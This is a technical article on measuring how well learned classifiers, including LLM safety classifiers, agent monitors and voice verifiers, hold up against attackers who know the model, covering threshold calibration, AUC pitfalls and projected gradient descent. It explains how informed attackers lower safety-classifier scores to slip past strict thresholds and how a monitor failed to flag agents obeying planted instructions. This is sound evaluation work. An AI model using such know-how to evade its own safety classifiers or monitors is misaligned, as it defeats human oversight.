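# Robustness of learned classifiers to attackers who know the model, at strict operating thresholds

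## Scores, thresholds and an attacker who knows the model

A learned classifier is a program that developers fit to labelled examples so that it can sort new inputs. Many security systems use one to control access. The classifier gives each input a number, called the score, and the system compares the score with a threshold to decide, for example, whether a caller gets into a bank account. Researchers who study the robustness of these systems try to find out how often they make errors when an attacker chooses the input to cause one. The question is hardest when the operator tolerates very few errors of one kind (1% or 0.1% or less) and the attacker knows how the classifier works. Most of the methods come from spam and malware filtering, image recognition, and voice and face verification. Developers of language models now face the same question with the classifiers that screen out harmful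 requests.

A voice verifier shows the mechanism in its plainest form. NIST's *2024 Speaker Recognition Evaluation Plan* (2024) sets the task for a series of tests that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has run since 1996. The system receives a recording of a known speaker and a test recording $x$, and has to say whether the known speaker talks in $x$. It answers with a log-likelihood ratio:

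$$s(x) = \log \frac{P(x \mid \text{the known speaker is present})}{P(x \mid \text{the known speaker is absent})}$$

A score of 0 means that the recording is equally probable either way. The verifier accepts the speaker if the score reaches the threshold, so a higher threshold keeps out more impostors but also more legitimate speakers.

A safety classifier flags harmful requests to a language model, or harmful answers from it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Anthropic built. It rescores the answer at every token (a word or part of a word) as the model writes, and the system blocks the output as soon as the score exceeds a threshold. Unlike with the verifier, a high score here leads to blocking, so raising the threshold makes the system more lenient. Some filters use two thresholds. SpamBayes, an email filter described in *Adversarial Machine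 Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), sorts messages into spam, legitimate mail and, between them, "unsure".

### Two errors with conflicting names

Either system can err in two ways. A false accept is an impostor, an attack or a harmful input that the system lets through. A false alarm is a legitimate input that the system refuses or flags. These and related terms have opposite meanings in different literatures.

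| | Voice verifier | Safety classifier |
|---|---|---|
| A high score indicates | the right speaker | harmful content |
| False accept | an impostor gets in | a harmful exchange gets through |
| Its name in the papers | false alarm, false acceptance, false positive | false negative, miss |
| False alarm | the right speaker stays out | a legitimate user meets a refusal |
| Its name in the papers | miss, missed detection, false rejection | false positive |

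The terms conflict because fields differ in which class they call "positive". *a-DCF* (Shim, Jung and colleagues, 2024), a paper on scoring voice verifiers, notes that the choice is arbitrary and follows its field in calling the genuine speaker positive, so a "false positive" in verification is an impostor who was accepted. People who build detectors call the thing they are looking for positive, so their "false positive" is a harmless input that the detector flagged. "False alarm" is more confusing still, since both NIST and *a-DCF* use it for an accepted impostor. Below, false accept and false alarm have the meanings in the left-hand column, whatever term a paper uses.

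The fields also differ in which error they limit. A threshold together with the two error rates it produces is an operating point, and a strict operating point holds a named error to about 1% or less. For speaker verification, NIST assumes that the right speaker turns up in only 1% or 0.5% of trials, so its cost function gives the rate of accepting impostors 99 or 199 times the weight of the rate of rejecting the right speaker. Safety classifiers instead limit false alarms because, as Sharma and colleagues explain, these frustrate legitimate users. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) sets thresholds so that its classifiers refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. Its final system flagged 0.05% of queries in a month of production traffic. A rate of "0.1%" therefore usually limits how often a verifier accepts an attacker, but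 for a safety classifier it limits how often legitimate users are refused and does not limit how often attacks succeed.

A verifier can make two kinds of false accept. It can accept a zero-effort impostor, who is the wrong person presenting an ordinary sample without trying to deceive the system, or a spoofing attack, which is an input made to pass as genuine, such as a cloned voice. *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025) assigns a separate penalty to each. This is sensible, because a verifier that rarely accepts zero-effort impostors may still accept many spoofing attacks.

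### The ROC curve and its neglected corner

One threshold gives one pair of error rates. Sliding the threshold across all its values gives a curve, the receiver operating characteristic or ROC. With $\tau$ for the threshold, a detector's curve plots its true-positive rate against its false-positive rate:

$$\text{TPR}(\tau) = \frac{tp}{tp+fn}, \qquad \text{FPR}(\tau) = \frac{fp}{fp+tn}$$

Here $tp$ counts the harmful inputs that the detector catches at $\tau$ and $fn$ counts those it misses, while $fp$ counts the harmless inputs it flags and $tn$ counts those it passes. For a safety classifier, the horizontal axis is the false-alarm rate and the vertical axis is one minus the false-accept rate. A verifier's labels are reversed, so its horizontal axis is the false-accept rate.

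The usual summary is the area under the curve, or AUC. A perfect score has an AUC of 1 and a useless one has an AUC of 0.5. *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023) explains that the AUC is also the chance that a randomly drawn positive input scores higher than a randomly drawn negative one. Only the order of the scores matters, so rescaling them without changing their order doesn't change the AUC. The AUC therefore can't be used to choose the threshold.

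A more serious problem is that the false-positive rates of interest, from 0 to 0.1%, cover only a thousandth of the horizontal axis, so they contribute almost nothing to the area under the curve. A detector that catches nothing until its false-positive rate reaches 0.1%, and everything from there on, has an AUC of 0.999, but it gives no protection to an operator who can tolerate a rate of only 0.05%.

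Real scores fail in this way too. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) studies privacy attacks that try to tell whether a given record was in a model's training data. Here the attacker uses the score, but the measurement problem is the same. A simple and popular attack guesses that a record was in the training data if the model's error on it is small. On an image classifier, this attack was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Yet it identified none of the training records at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and it did no better than chance at any false-positive rate below 20%. Its most confident 1% of guesses were right 48% of the time. Similarly, in *ImpMIA* (2025), two scores both reach an AUC of about 0.81, but one fails at low false-positive rates.

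One repair is the partial AUC, described in *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate* (2019), which counts only the area over a chosen range of false-positive rates. Carlini and colleagues recommend drawing the whole curve on logarithmic axes and, if a single number is needed, quoting the true-positive rate at a fixed low false-positive rate. That number can be noisy, as *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) points out for probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. The paper instead uses the area between false-positive rates of 0.1% and 10%, with those rates on a logarithmic axis. This gives half the weight to rates below 1%, compared with about 9% in an ordinary partial AUC over the same range. It is an improvement, but the other half still goes to rates between 1% and 10%, and the 0.05% of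 traffic that Cunningham and colleagues flagged is below the range.

The equal error rate is a popular summary of performance in voice verification. It is the error rate at the threshold where the false acceptance rate equals the false rejection rate. Shim and colleagues object that an application generally needs one of these two rates to be low, and the equal error rate does not account for this.

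### The threat model

All these rates depend on who supplies the inputs. A threat model is a set of assumptions about the attacker, normally covering their goal, knowledge and capability. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one no experiment could refute the claim that the defence works.

An attacker usually wants a false accept, either to pass as a particular speaker or to get harmful content past the classifier, but some attackers want false alarms. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, distinguishes attacks on integrity, which get past a system that otherwise runs normally, from attacks on availability, which disrupt the system for legitimate users.

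Biggio and Roli divide what an attacker can know into the training data, the features the classifier uses, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. An attack with full knowledge of these is "white-box". An attacker with partial knowledge might know the features and the type of model but not its parameters. They can collect similar data, train a substitute, attack it and hope that the same attack works on the original. An attacker with only query access submits inputs and watches the responses. How much this reveals depends on whether the system returns the score or only the decision. Even this attacker, Biggio and Roli add, knows what the system is for and roughly what kind of data it was trained on. For a system with a threshold, the list of what an attacker can know also includes the threshold. An informed attacker knows the model, its defence and its threshold.

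*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) points out that authors use "white-box", "grey-box" and "black-box" to mean slightly different things, so it is safer to write out what the attacker has access to. The paper also says that a convincing threat model grants the attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm and the ability to send queries.

Capability means what the attacker may do to the input, and how often they may try. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest change that the threat model allows, under some measure of distance $D$. For images a common choice permits every pixel to move by at most $\epsilon$. For malware such a distance makes little sense, and the requirement is that the altered program still does its damage. Carlini and colleagues define robustness as the loss in the worst case within the budget, averaged over inputs. If each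 admitted impostor counts as a loss of 1, a verifier's worst-case false-accept rate is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{x' :\, D(x,x') \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}\{s(x') \ge \tau\}\right]$$

where $x$ is an impostor's recording, $x'$ an altered version of it, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the altered version passes. With a budget of zero this is the ordinary false-accept rate. With a larger budget nobody can usually compute the maximum exactly, so an evaluator runs an attack and reports the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal and pass the threshold. A poor attack makes that number small for the wrong reason.

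Limits on queries and labour are harder to formalise. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) counts computing effort among the attacker's capabilities, whereas *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* argues that a defence gains nothing by making an attack take ten seconds instead of one. Both positions seem right for different amounts of effort, since a ten-second attack is still easy to carry out, but needing a hundred hours of skilled work for each success might deter an attacker.

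### Kerckhoffs' principle

Operators of deployed systems seldom publish their models. Sharma and colleagues say they left out some details of their classifiers to keep the system secure. Evaluators still tend to assume that the attacker knows the model. They follow a rule that Auguste Kerckhoffs set down for military ciphers in 1883, that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

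Carlini and colleagues apply the rule to classifiers and say which secrets a defender may still rely on. The defender must be able to replace the secret easily after a leak, and an attacker must not be able to extract it by querying the system. Random numbers that the system generates anew for each input qualify. A threshold meets only the first condition. It is easy to change, but if a verifier returns its scores along with its decisions, an attacker can tell that the threshold lies between the highest score refused and the lowest score admitted, and can narrow that gap with more queries.

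The other argument for testing with full knowledge is that a system that withstands every attacker with full knowledge also withstands those with less, while the converse is false. A test supports this conclusion only if it was a good one. Some defences distort the gradients that an attack would follow, so a standard white-box attack fails while an attack that uses only queries succeeds. This is why researchers insist on adaptive attacks, which are designed against the particular defence under test.

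Some researchers only partly accept the assumption that the attacker knows the model. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, grant that an attacker may know the classifier but find it less plausible that they also know a separate detector used with it. Das, Tian and colleagues (2020), in *The Attacker's Perspective on Automatic Speaker Verification*, ask why anybody with full access to a verifier would bother to forge a voice. This objection confuses knowing a system with controlling it. Someone with a copy of the model can test attacks on the copy but must still get a forged voice past the deployed system. The white-box figure is probably too pessimistic as a forecast of what typical attackers will achieve, but it is the better guide to how much of a system's security would survive a leak.

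### Adversarial examples, from spam to images

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning system give a wrong output. Biggio and Roli date the research to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, studied spam filters. A linear filter adds up a weight for each word in the message. A spammer who knows the weights can misspell the words that raise the total most and add a few words typical of legitimate mail that lower it most, bringing the total under the threshold while keeping the message readable.

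An attacker can evade nonlinear classifiers by following the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input moves the score fastest. Biggio and colleagues did this in 2013 against nonlinear classifiers and neural networks, which researchers had hoped would be harder to fool. In the same year Šrndić and Laskov attacked their own detector of malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive strategy got only 0.025% of the malicious files past it. They wrongly credited the classifier's nonlinearity, when the reason was that their attack suited linear classifiers. They later used the gradient method to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable.

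Szegedy and colleagues (2013) arrived at nearly the same technique while trying to understand what deep image networks had learned. They looked for the smallest change to a picture that would alter the network's answer. They expected visible changes to objects or backgrounds, but found changes that people could hardly see. The result made the subject famous and encouraged what Biggio and Roli regard as a misconception, that an adversarial example should be as small a change as possible. Attackers will instead push the score as far as their budget allows. At a strict operating point they may have to, since an input that scores only slightly higher for "same speaker" than for "different speaker" can still fall well short of the threshold.

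### Ordinary inputs and chosen ones

An operator sets the threshold using a calibration set, which is held-out data used only for this purpose. The resulting error rate weights each kind of input by how often it occurs in that data. An attacker can instead search for any input that passes, however rare. At a false-accept rate of 0.1%, even someone who knows nothing about the model and submits 1,000 independent ordinary recordings has a 63% chance that at least one is accepted.

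More random testing may still miss a fault that an attacker can find. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but an attacker who can search for the failing input needs to find it only once. In a white-box attack on a neural voice verifier, listed in a survey by Das and colleagues, the success rate rose from 1.33% before the attackers optimised their perturbations against the model to 90.19% afterwards. The optimised perturbations were designed to survive playback in a room.

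The false-alarm rate of a safety classifier is less exposed than its false-accept rate, because legitimate users do not look for phrasings that will get them refused. The false-alarm rate can drift as their habits change, but normally nobody is deliberately changing it. The false-accept rate has no such protection, and it cannot be measured from a set of ordinary conversations. Cunningham and colleagues could calculate a refusal rate from their traffic logs, but to learn what got past the classifier they needed an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming, which is organised attempts to defeat a system in order to test it.

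## Setting a strict threshold and what it guarantees

Operators of voice verifiers and safety classifiers limit one error and, within that limit, want as few errors of the other kind as possible. Statisticians call this the Neyman-Pearson problem, after Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who formulated it for hypothesis tests in the 1930s. Rigollet and Tong (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints*, study it for classifiers. In its simplest form it reads

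$$\min_{h} R_1(h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R_0(h) \le \alpha$$

where $h$ is the classifier, $R_0$ the rate of the error that the operator limits, $\alpha$ the limit and $R_1$ the rate of the other error. For the verifier, $R_0$ is the rate of accepting zero-effort impostors. For the safety classifier it is the false-alarm rate.

Most training methods minimise the total number of errors, which gives little weight to errors on a rare class. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion*, tried to find posts about real strikes on a Chinese microblogging site where censors delete many such posts. Five standard classifiers missed between 67% and 100% of them. When the researchers limited the miss rate to 20%, the same five methods missed between 15% and 20%. They also proved that the best classifier under a Neyman-Pearson limit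 stays the same when the proportions of the two classes change. This is useful in security, where attackers decide how often to attack.

By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the optimal test computes the ratio of the input's probability under one class to its probability under the other and compares it with a threshold. NIST's log-likelihood ratio is the logarithm of such a ratio. If a verifier computed it exactly, no other test with the same false-accept rate would reject fewer genuine speakers. But the lemma assumes that impostors follow a known distribution, so its guarantee does not cover a cloned voice that comes from a different one.

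In practice nobody knows either distribution. Developers have only a sample, which can be unrepresentative, so they can enforce the limit only with high probability, as Rigollet and Tong note. A complete claim contains two numbers, the limit $\alpha$ and the chance $\delta$ that the threshold breaks it. For example, "at most 0.1%, with 95% confidence" means $\alpha = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.05$.

### The order-statistic rule

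The obvious way to set a threshold is to score the calibration set and choose the value that a share $\alpha$ of the scores exceeds. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) tried this in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, using 1,000 simulated data sets of 1,000 points each and an error limit of 5%. Only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true error rate below 5%, because the estimated threshold is too low about as often as it is too high. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several splits of the data, did no better.

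Their remedy is to raise the threshold by a margin that depends on the size of the calibration set. For both the verifier and the safety classifier, the error to limit is an ordinary input that scores too high, so one rule serves for both. The developer takes $n$ calibration inputs of the relevant kind (impostors for the verifier, harmless exchanges for the safety classifier) that played no part in training. The developer then sorts their scores as $T_{(1)} \le \dots \le T_{(n)}$ and uses the $k$-th as the threshold, with the smallest $k$ for which

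$$v(k) = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} (1-\alpha)^j \alpha^{\,n-j} \le \delta$$

To see why this works, suppose that scores vary continuously, and let $q$ be the score exceeded by exactly a share $\alpha$ of all such inputs. The threshold $T_{(k)}$ breaks the limit only if it lies below $q$, which requires at least $k$ of the $n$ calibration scores to lie below $q$. Each does so with probability $1-\alpha$, so $v(k)$ is the binomial probability that $k or more do. This result holds for any classifier and any continuous score distribution.

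*Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (Deng, 2026) gives a short proof that also covers tied scores, provided that the system refuses only inputs that score strictly above the threshold. This condition matters if a classifier rounds its scores, because a system that also refuses inputs scoring exactly at the threshold could refuse a whole block of tied inputs and exceed its limit.

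A similar rule comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that attach error rates to predictions. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa et al., 2025) uses it to set the threshold of a detector of manipulated images at the $k$-th lowest calibration score, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. This keeps the error rate at or below $\alpha$ on average over possible calibration sets, but the rate for the one set the developer draws can be higher. With 999 calibration inputs and a limit of 0.1%, the threshold is the highest score, and the chance that the true rate exceeds 0.1% is $0.999^{999}$, or 37%.

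### How many calibration inputs a strict limit needs

The safest threshold that the order-statistic rule can offer is the highest calibration score, $k = n$. It fails if all $n$ scores lie below $q$, which has probability $(1-\alpha)^n$. Setting this to at most $\delta$ gives the smallest usable calibration set:

$$n \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log (1-\alpha)}$$

| Limit on the error rate | Inputs needed for 95% confidence |
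|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

At strict limits, the required number of inputs is close to $3/\alpha$. The same numbers apply to checking an existing threshold on new data. If 299 independent inputs produce no errors, we can claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 1%, but we cannot claim a stricter limit. With one error, the same claim needs 473 inputs. For $k$ errors among $m$ inputs, *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of when an image classifier should decline to answer, uses the standard Clopper-Pearson upper bound, which is the $1-\delta$ quantile of a $\text{Beta}(k+1, m-k)$ distribution.

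Many researchers have too little data for the limit they want. Deng had 150 images of flawless products for calibration, which can support a limit of 1.98% at best. Even a threshold set at the highest of the 150 scores gives only 78% confidence of meeting a 1% limit. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested monitors for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. One test set had only 23 independent harmless cases for calibration, and a 10% limit needs 29. Gao's procedure therefore set no threshold, and the monitor raised no alarms. Gao does not count the resulting false-alarm rate of zero as a success.

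A larger calibration set also lets the developer set the threshold less cautiously. With 10,000 inputs and a limit of 0.1%, about ten scores should lie above the threshold, and their positions depend largely on chance. The values in the next table come from the binomial formula.

| Rule | Calibration inputs above the threshold | Average true rate | Range that holds the true rate 95% of the time | Chance that it exceeds 0.1% |
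|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the observed rate to 0.1% | 10 | 0.11% | 0.055% to 0.184% | 58% |
| Conformal | 9 | 0.10% | 0.048% to 0.171% | 46% |
| Order statistic, 95% confidence | 4 | 0.05% | 0.016% to 0.102% | 3% |

A developer who sees exactly ten false alarms in 10,000 inputs and reports "0.1%" may have a system whose true rate is half that or nearly double. The order-statistic rule avoids this by setting the threshold for half the permitted rate, which lowers detection somewhat. With 100,000 inputs, the rule would allow 83 above the threshold, for an average true rate of 0.084%. This would recover most of the lost detection.

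Cruder bounds are too loose to be useful at target rates near 0.1%. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) describes setting the threshold of an unsafe-input detector with a general inequality about empirical distributions, which adds $\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ to the target rate. With $n = 10{,}000$ inputs and 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), the added term is 1.36 percentage points, so a developer who aims for 0.1% can guarantee only 1.46%. Reducing the added term to 0.1 percentage points would take about 1.8 million inputs.

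Assuming a shape for the score distribution also reduces the data needed. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, do this for medical problems by assuming that the data are Gaussian. Without that assumption, a 5% limit needs 59 cases of the rarer type for calibration alone, and a well-known lung cancer data set contains only 31. Their method has no such minimum. The assumption is dangerous for a strict limit, because it has to hold far out in the tail, where there are few data to check it. If scores are Gaussian, a threshold of 3.09 standard deviations gives an error rate of 0.1%. If they instead follow a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom and the same variance, the rate is about 0.5%, even though the two curves look much alike near the middle.

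### What has to hold for the guarantee

All these calculations assume that the calibration inputs are independent draws from the population on which the system will be used. Voice data often violate this assumption. Recordings of 100 people yield 4,950 pairs of different speakers, but the effective sample is much smaller because each person appears in 99 pairs, so one voice that resembles many others affects many scores at once.

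The developer also has to count false alarms per complete task or answer. A monitor may have several chances to raise an alarm during one agent's task. Gao calculates that if each chance has an independent 5% false-alarm rate, ten chances produce at least one false alarm in 40% of harmless tasks. The monitor's calibration set therefore has to consist of whole tasks, each represented by its highest score. Similarly, if a safety classifier rescores an answer at every token, its threshold has to be set on the highest score in each complete answer, since ten thousand tokens from twenty conversations don't count as ten thousand inputs.

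Trying several thresholds or classifiers on the same calibration data and keeping the best also weakens the guarantee, because the best one may have done well by luck. *ShiftGuard* fixes its list of candidates before looking at any calibration labels and requires the bound to hold for all of them at once. The simplest way to do this is to divide $\delta$ by the number of candidates. For 100 candidates and a limit of 0.1%, the minimum rises from 2,995 inputs to 7,598. It grows slowly with the number of candidates because it depends on $\delta$ only through its logarithm.

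Even when every assumption holds, up to one threshold in twenty can exceed a false-alarm limit set with 95% confidence. Deng set three thresholds for a detector of flaws in magnetic tiles, using a different random split of the data for each and a false-alarm limit of 10%. On 786 new images of flawless tiles, the false-alarm rates were 4.8%, 5.2% and 12.3%. The 12.3% rate may be one of the failures that the guarantee allows.

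More calibration data will not fix errors caused by a change in the population. In one of Gao's experiments, thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10% produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0% on the test data, which Gao attributes to a mismatch between the calibration and test sets. A change to the model can also raise the false-alarm rate. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) found that an update to a language model raised a probe's rate from 1% to 15%.

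### A strict limit on false accepts

An attacker is the most extreme change in population, since they choose their inputs after the developer has set the threshold. How much protection remains depends on which error the developer limited. A simple model of a voice verifier shows the effect when the limit is on false accepts. Suppose that zero-effort impostors have scores with a standard normal distribution, $N(0,1)$, and genuine speakers have scores of $N(4,1)$. An attacker's perturbation budget allows them to add 3 to an impostor's score. With $\Phi$ for the standard normal distribution function and $g$ for the attacker's gain, the attack success rate at a false-accept limit of $\alpha$ is

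$$1 - \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) - g\big)$$

| Zero-effort impostors accepted | Threshold | Attack success | Genuine speakers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 75% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 46% | 18% |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 24% | 39% |

Tightening the false-accept limit from 0.1% to 0.01% cuts zero-effort false accepts by 90%, but it only about halves the attack success rate, from 46% to 24%, and it more than doubles the share of genuine speakers who are locked out. Because the normal distribution has thin tails, each tenfold cut in false accepts raises the threshold by only 0.6 to 0.8, whereas the attack raised the impostor's score by 3. To bring attack success down to 1%, the operator would need a threshold of 5.33, which would admit about one zero-effort impostor in 20 million but reject 91% of genuine speakers.

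A strict limit helps because every increase in the threshold makes the attack harder, especially for an attacker with a smaller gain. An attacker who can add only 1 to the score succeeds 1.8% of the time at the 0.1% limit and 0.3% at the 0.01% limit. But an evaluator can learn the gain $g$ only by attacking the system, because the verifier's advertised error rate contains no information about it.

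### A strict limit on false alarms

A safety classifier blocks whatever scores above the threshold, so the attacker instead tries to score low. Suppose harmless exchanges have scores distributed as $N(0,1)$ and attacks have scores distributed as $N(3,1)$. The last column gives the detection rate after an attacker finds a way to lower the score of each attack by 1.

| False alarms | Threshold | Attacks detected | Detected after the attacker lowers the score by 1 |
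|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 75% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 46% | 14% |

The thresholds and the figures of 75% and 46% are the same as for the verifier, because both calculations measure how much of an $N(3,1)$ distribution lies above the threshold. That share was the attacker's success rate against the verifier, but it is the defender's success rate with the safety classifier. Tightening the allowed false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% therefore raises attack success from 25% to 54% before the attacker tries to evade the classifier, and from 63% to 86% afterwards.

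At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the classifier misses six attacks in seven when the attacker lowers the scores. The AUC falls only from 98% to 92%, and is the same for both budgets, so a reader who saw only the AUC would probably think the classifier was still good.

A strict limit on false accepts makes the attacker's task harder, while a strict limit on false alarms makes it easier. Neither limit bounds the attack success rate, because the developer calculates the limited rate from ordinary inputs alone, and those inputs are the same whatever scores the attacks receive. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* states the lack of a bound for the false-alarm rate in its discussion of thresholds.

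Measurements on real detectors match the model. The image detector that Yun and colleagues built reaches an AUC of 99.99% against AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, when the attacker ignores the detector. They then let an informed attacker change every pixel by up to 8/255 of its range to fool the image classifier and evade the detector. This attack failed on 34% of images at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and on 81% at a false-alarm rate of 50%. The second figure is of little use, since the system must refuse half of all legitimate images to reach it. Another attack, which directly lowered the detector's score, failed on only 21% to 23% of images at the 5% rate. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% could not improve these results, because every attack that passes at 5% also passes under a more lenient threshold.

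A similar gap can appear even when no attacker targets the detector. One of Gao's monitors read an agent's internal activations to predict whether it would carry out an instruction that an attacker had planted in its data. The monitor had an AUC of 0.92, but at the threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction. That sample is smaller than the minimum of 40 that Gao had fixed in advance, but zero out of 38 would still be unlikely if the true detection rate were much above 8%.

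### Thresholds chosen on the test set

A deployed system must use a threshold chosen in advance. Many published results instead use a threshold chosen on the test data, which overstates the system's performance in two ways.

The smaller effect is statistical. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 harmless test inputs and sets the threshold so that exactly one scores above it. The reported false-alarm rate is 0.1% by construction, but the true rate at such a threshold averages 0.2%. The reported detection rate was measured at this more lenient threshold, so it is too high for a system that keeps its true false-alarm rate to 0.1%.

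The larger effect comes from adjusting the threshold to the attack, which voice researchers do whenever they report an equal error rate for spoofing attacks. *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems* (2025) gives a formula that sets the threshold using the scores of the evaluated recordings. These include the attacks' scores, which no operator has when setting the threshold.

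In the example above, the verifier's scores follow $N(0,1)$ for zero-effort impostors and $N(4,1)$ for genuine speakers, so the false-acceptance and false-rejection rates are both 2.3% at a threshold of 2. For attacks that score $N(3,1)$, the two rates are equal at a threshold of 3.5, where both are 31%. A paper would report equal error rates of 2.3% and 31%, but no single threshold achieves both. A threshold of 2 would admit 84% of the attacks, and a threshold of 3.5 would reject 31% of genuine speakers.

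Shim and colleagues object that the equal error rate ignores an application's need to keep one error low, and a second verifier illustrates this. Its impostor scores match the original verifier's, but its genuine speakers score higher on average and vary more, with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2. Both verifiers have an equal error rate of 2.3%, but at a false-accept rate of 0.1% the second rejects 7% of genuine speakers, whereas the original rejects 18%. A bank that must hold false accepts to 0.1% would much prefer the second system, but couldn't tell the two apart by their equal error rates.

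Finally, the equal error rate does not depend on the scale of the scores, as *t-EER* (2023) points out in evaluating verifiers and spoofing detectors together. If a new microphone added 1 to every score, the equal error rate would stay at 2.3%, but the false-accept rate at a fixed threshold of 3.09 would rise from 0.1% to 1.8%. The paper reasonably defends the equal error rate as a measure of how well scores separate two classes, and leaves the choice of threshold outside its scope.

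### Base rates

A false-alarm rate is the share of legitimate inputs that are wrongly refused, so the number of wrong refusals depends on the number of legitimate inputs. Suppose a language model handles a million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. The following figures use the detection rates of the safety classifier above, before the attacker adapts.

| False-alarm rate | Harmful exchanges blocked | Legitimate exchanges blocked | Share of blocked exchanges that are harmful |
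|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75 | 9,999 | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 46 | 1,000 | 4.4% |
| 0.01% | 24 | 100 | 19% |

In general, if a share $\pi$ of exchanges is harmful, the detection rate is $d$ and the false-alarm rate is $f$, then the share of blocked exchanges that are harmful is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

When $\pi$ is one in 10,000, even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means that more than 95% of refusals are wrong. The rate is less alarming for an individual user. If wrong refusals were random, someone with one exchange a day would have a 31% chance of at least one in a year. They probably aren't random, because a classifier that looks for dangerous chemistry will make most of its errors on people who ask about chemistry. Some of those people may be wrongly refused every week, while most users never are.

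Base rates explain why developers of safety classifiers accept a budget as strict as 0.1% even though it helps attackers. At 1%, the classifier in the table would catch 29 more harmful exchanges a day but would also wrongly refuse about 9,000 more harmless ones. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile is a judgement about how much harm one missed exchange can do, not a statistical question. Weighted detection costs, common in voice verification, make that judgement explicit. A Neyman-Pearson limit leaves it implicit in the choice of $\alpha$, but has the advantage of not requiring an estimate of $\pi$, which attackers can change from one day to the next.

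## Designing an attack on a known classifier and checking its strength

The verifier example assumed that the attacker could add 3 to an impostor's score. To measure the gain on a real system, an evaluator has to search the inputs within the perturbation budget for the one that scores highest. There are too many to try them all. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers. Even if each number could only rise, fall or stay the same, there would be $3^{3072}$ combinations. Evaluators follow the gradient instead, and most of what they know about doing this well comes from work on image classifiers.

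### Projected gradient descent

The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps along the gradient and returns to the budget whenever a step leaves it. Suppose the attacker may change each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, by at most $\epsilon = 8/255$. They want to raise an objective $L$ that measures how close the attack is to success. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, describe the procedure:

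1. Start from a random image $x_0$ within the budget around the original $x$.
2. Calculate the gradient of $L$ with respect to each of the 3,072 values. Developers use the same routine to train the network, except that they vary the weights and the attacker varies the image.
3. Move every value by a small step $\alpha$, up if its gradient is positive and down if it is negative.
4. Clip any value that is now more than $\epsilon$ from the original, or outside the range from 0 to 1.
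5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, sometimes a thousand times.

With $\Pi$ for the clipping, each round computes

$$x_{i+1} = \Pi\big(x_i + \alpha \,\text{sign}(\nabla L(x_i))\big)$$

When the budget limits the change to each pixel value separately, each step uses only the sign of the gradient, because the objective rises fastest when every value moves by the full step. If the budget instead limits the total Euclidean distance, the step follows the gradient itself. A careful attacker also keeps the best image found during the search and repeats the search from other starting points.

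Small changes are effective because their effects add up across many values. If a score were linear, with weights that average 0.05 in size, moving each of the 3,072 values by 8/255 (about 3% of its range) in the right direction would change the score by about 4.8.

Early attacks looked for the smallest change to an image that altered its label. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, explain why PGD is simpler. Requiring the label to change puts a complicated condition on the image, so the early attacks had to minimise a weighted sum of the size of the change and a loss, and the weight had to be tuned. PGD instead limits the size of the change, which clipping can enforce, and moves the complicated function into the objective.

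### Why the objective should be the distance to the threshold

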